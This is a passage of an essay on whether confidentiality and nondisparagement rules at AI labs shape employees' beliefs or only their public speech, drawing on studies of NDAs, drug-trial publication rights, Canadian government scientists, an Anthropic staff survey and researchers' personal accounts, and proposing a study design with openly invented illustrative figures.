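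The setting resembles an AI lab in that many lab employees work in California and their industry uses confidentiality agreements heavily. However, the laws protected complaints about unlawful conduct, which an ordinary worker can often recognise, whereas a lab researcher may want to criticise a lawful safety test that few people understand. Glassdoor's reviewers are also anonymous, and the effect on people who speak under their own names could be larger, because they have more to fear from a contract, or smaller, because they still have to worry about their careers.

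Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened nondisclosure agreements, companies received more press coverage, the articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The articles are evidence about speech, while the share prices are indirect evidence of what outsiders believe, because prices move when investors revise their opinion of a company. In an early draft, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, report that after similar laws, workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster. These results are encouraging evidence about conduct, but they don't show whether employees had ever stopped noticing the dangers they could not discuss.

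People who signed secret settlements over assault or harassment have described how silence could leave them isolated, afraid of being sued and struggling to find work (Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, 2026). They had clearly not forgotten what happened to them, but few workplace disagreements are as memorable as an assault.

### Drug companies' rights over papers

Drug trials are a closer parallel to pre-publication review. A company pays academic doctors to test its product and often keeps the right to see, or even block, the resulting paper. These terms often appear in the trial's protocol, a detailed plan that an ethics committee must approve and keep on file. Outsiders can therefore compare the terms with the published paper, which they cannot do for an AI lab.

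In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues reported on 88 trial protocols approved in Denmark, 44 from the mid-1990s and 44 from 2004. The sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Of the older protocols, 91% limited the researchers' right to publish, and none of the papers from those trials disclosed this.

In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined a larger sample of 647 protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 included an agreement about publication, and in 86% of those the company could at least review a paper before the researchers submitted it. Some companies could also refuse permission to publish. Kasenda and colleagues had hoped to count the two powers separately but found the wording too ambiguous.

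They then compared 268 of the protocols with the published papers:

| What the paper told readers | Papers | Company had a right to review or block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had such a right | 46 | 45 | 98% |
| Nothing about publication rights | 197 | 177 | 90% |
| The researchers were free to publish | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| All papers | 268 | 240 | 90% |

A reader who found no mention of publication rights learned nothing from that, since the share with a restriction was 90% either way. Even with a statement that the researchers were free to publish, the share was 72%. Readers had no way to know whether the statements made despite a restriction were honest. Some may have been, because a doctor might not regard a right to comment as a restriction, or might have negotiated better terms later.

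These studies measure contractual rights and disclosure. They do not show how often companies used those rights, because Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the researchers. Papers appeared for 61% of the trials with a restriction and 72% of those without one, but the second group had only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers rather than companies ran most of those 39 trials, which could also have affected whether papers appeared.

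No one asked the doctors whether working under these rules had changed their opinion of the drugs. They were probably better placed than lab researchers to keep their own opinion, because they worked for a hospital or university that could take their side against a sponsor, whereas researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind have no second institution to do this for them. In a 2004 survey that Kasenda and colleagues cite, about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would refuse a contract that let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish.

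### Canadian government scientists

The limits on Canadian government scientists in the early 2010s were more like message discipline. Many departments made scientists get approval from communications staff before speaking to journalists. In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, sent a survey to 15,398 of them, and 4,069 answered.

Of those who answered, 90% felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 86% thought they would face censure or retaliation for telling the public about their department's actions if it made a decision that could harm public health or the environment. Far fewer, 37%, said managers or public relations staff had stopped them from answering a question from the public or the media in the previous five years. The gap suggests a chilling effect, though some of those who weren't stopped may never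 have received a question.

The survey also found that 24% had been asked to leave out or change information for non-scientific reasons. The union opposed the government's policy, and angry scientists were probably more likely to reply. Even if no one who ignored the survey had received such a request, however, the number would still be large:

4,069 × 24% ≈ 980 scientists

The union asked again in 2017, after a new government had relaxed the rules. The share who felt unable to speak freely to the media had fallen to 53%. That is a big improvement, but it suggests that people can still be afraid to speak after a rule is gone. Some former OpenAI staff had the same experience after the company released them from their nondisparagement agreements.

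The union measured scientists' beliefs about freedom and interference, but did not ask whether a fisheries scientist who had kept quiet for five years had come to think fish stocks were healthier. The scientists had secure jobs, a union and no shares in their employer. An AI researcher has more to lose by speaking and more to gain from the employer's success, so the Canadian figures may understate how constrained a lab's staff would feel under similar rules.

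### Why Anthropic's staff expect so much from AI

Anthropic has compared its employees' beliefs with the public's. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

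The two groups did not answer under the same conditions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, 1,334 employees took part in an internal poll over four days in August, while a polling company surveyed 10,980 adults who had signed up for its online panel. The adults could answer "don't know". Depending on the question, 12–21% did so, and the analysis left them out. If 21% did so on the Nobel question, the share of all adults who expected such a discovery would be:

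39% × 0.79 ≈ 31%

This widens the gap. The public's answer also changed quickly, to 44% in a repeat survey in September, but neither adjustment comes close to explaining the 52-point difference.

The difference could come from selection, influence or better information, and a single survey cannot tell them apart. Here are four invented histories of 100 recruits that would all produce Anthropic's result:

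| Explanation | Recruits who expected a Nobel-level discovery when they joined | What happened next | Share of remaining staff who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at hiring | 91 | Nobody changed their mind or left | 91% |
| Selection by leaving | 70 | 23 of the 30 doubters left | 91% |
| Influence | 39 | 52 of the 61 doubters adopted their colleagues' view | 91% |
| Better information | 39 | What 52 of the 61 doubters saw at work convinced them | 91% |

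Selection must account for some of the gap, because people who expect little from AI seldom apply to an AI lab. Anthropic also tries to select recruits by motive. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it asks candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. Among AI experts in general, 73% were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That question concerned hopes rather than AI's abilities, but the result shows that a 50-point gap can exist between a profession and the public without one company's rules to explain it.

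Employees also see things that the public doesn't. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Someone who sees this every day has good reason to expect rapid progress. But staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so outdated public knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap.

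Better information can also make people more cautious. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects the staff were thinking of earlier research in which people's impressions of how much AI helped them differed from the measured effect.

It is harder to assess whether the company influenced its employees' beliefs. Amodei has been predicting AI with Nobel-level ability since 2024, so an employee who says in a company poll that they expect it is agreeing with the boss. This might have led a few people to exaggerate, but Amodei and the staff could equally agree because they have seen the same evidence. If the prediction came true, it would show that the staff were right but not how they came to believe it, since the lab could have hired people who already did.

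The Nobel question is also a poor test of speech limits, because Anthropic has no reason to stop its staff from predicting impressive discoveries. A question like "Does Anthropic test its models well enough?" would be a better test, because the company has an obvious interest in the answer and employees are less free to discuss it with outsiders.

### People who joined, stayed or left

First-person accounts can show changes that a single survey misses. The clearest is probably that of Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. So his views had changed while he was still at Google, but he felt freer to discuss them after he left.

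Geoffrey Hinton's account is evidence that a researcher can work under a company's limits without adopting its view. So is Daniel Kokotajlo's, since he lost confidence in OpenAI while working there. But Hinton was 75 and world-famous, and Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth. People with less independence might have reacted differently.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov recalls joining the company in a junior role in 2022 and soon doubting that its AI safety research would work for much more powerful models. He found his colleagues brilliant and the leaders open to criticism, and he knew that he tended to trust his own theories too much. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. By December he still felt that the company was "not doing what matters", but he could not win the arguments and decided that he needed better ones.

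Psychologists would expect friendly pressure much like this to change people's minds, yet Vendrov says he kept his doubts. He seems to have trusted them less, though. It is hard to say whether that was a mistake, because losing an argument to well-informed colleagues is a good reason to be less sure of oneself. He also had chances to object, so a ban on speech cannot explain why he held back.

There are reasons to be careful with the story. Vendrov wrote it more than three years later, mostly from memory, although he quotes a few lines from his journal. He chose emotional moments partly because they were easier to share without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. If a technical result had changed his mind about Anthropic's research, he might have had to leave it out, which would make personalities and office culture seem more important than they were.

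In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, announced that he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude. In the announcement, published before he started the job, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. His worries about competition between labs also applied to Anthropic. Taking the job therefore did not require him to hide his fears or give them up.

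Carlsmith's statement cannot show how the job later affected his views, but it is a useful baseline. If he gave a much lower figure in 2028, readers could ask him what had changed. They would still have to work out whether he had new evidence, had adopted his colleagues' outlook, or was being more careful in public. A confidential answer given the same day as the public one would show whether the last was true.

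In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. He has spent his career mainly in universities, so his advice is not evidence of how working at a lab affects beliefs. If people followed it, though, the results of surveys of lab staff would shift even if nobody changed their mind. If 40 of a lab's 100 employees were seriously worried and 20 of them left, the worried share would fall from 40% to 25%.

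Bengio's history shows that researchers can avoid an uncomfortable belief even when no company limits their speech. In 2023 he wrote that he had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, and described how much researchers want to feel good about their work. People at labs want this too, so even if their beliefs do drift towards the lab's view, its contracts might have little to do with it.

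Accounts like these are unlikely to include a typical case of influence. A person whose opinion gradually moved towards the lab's would probably describe the change as learning, or not notice it, and would have little reason to write an essay about it. People who quit in protest have a better story and are freer to tell it. Beth Barnes, for example, had already left OpenAI when she gave her account of why researchers keep quiet.

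### The study nobody has done

A better study would confidentially survey the same people at several labs with different speech rules before they were hired, at intervals while they worked there, and after they left. It would also follow people who received an offer but took a job elsewhere, since everyone's opinion of AI may change over the same years.

Each round needs at least two questions about the same subject, such as "did the lab test its last model well enough?" and "what would you say about this in public?" If the answer to the second changes and the first stays the same, the lab has affected only what the person says. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who think the labs test their models well enough:

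| Group | Before hiring | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a lab with strict limits | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Joined a lab with loose limits | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Took a job elsewhere | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

Employees could have become 5 points more confident without working at either lab, so working at the strict lab added 15 points and working at the loose lab added 7. The 8-point difference might be due to the strict lab's tighter limits on speech, or to its employees seeing that it tests its models better.

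Some of the questions should therefore have answers that will eventually be known, such as whether outside testers will find a serious flaw in the next model. If staff become more confident, they have probably learned something if their forecasts also become more accurate; otherwise, influence is more likely. The interviews after people leave would also help, because knowledge should last, whereas an opinion that depends on colleagues' approval or on owning the company's shares may weaken within a year or two.

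If 20% of staff change their minds at one lab and 10% at another, researchers would need about 200 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is manageable, but the small number of labs is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in leadership, products and the sort of people they hire, and even with 10,000 interviews, researchers could not separate these differences from the effect of the labs' speech rules.

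A rule change within one lab would be more informative. Google has dropped its nondisparagement clause for new hires in London but kept it in older contracts. Employees on those contracts have also worked there longer, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the clause. If Google waived the older clauses too, researchers could question the same employees before and after. If those employees spoke more critically but their confidential opinions stayed the same, the clause had suppressed criticism without changing what they believed.

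Employees would need to trust that their managers would never see the answers. An outside body could run the study, and there is some hope that staff would be frank with it. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems that they have not shared with senior managers, though they also warn of self-censorship. For the most sensitive questions, the researchers could ask everyone to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell what a particular "yes" means. If 70% of a large group answered "yes" to "have you kept a serious safety concern to yourself?", about 50 points of that would come from the coin, and the true share would be:

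(70% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 40%

The method needs a larger sample, and because it gives only the share of a group with hidden concerns, it could not track one person's change of mind. It would still show whether those concerns became more common after a lab tightened its rules.

Anthropic gathered 1,334 answers in four days, so labs can survey their staff. They would find it harder to let an outsider keep the answers and publish the results, whatever they were. They would also have to survey people before they join, because employees can't reliably recall what they believed before working at the lab.
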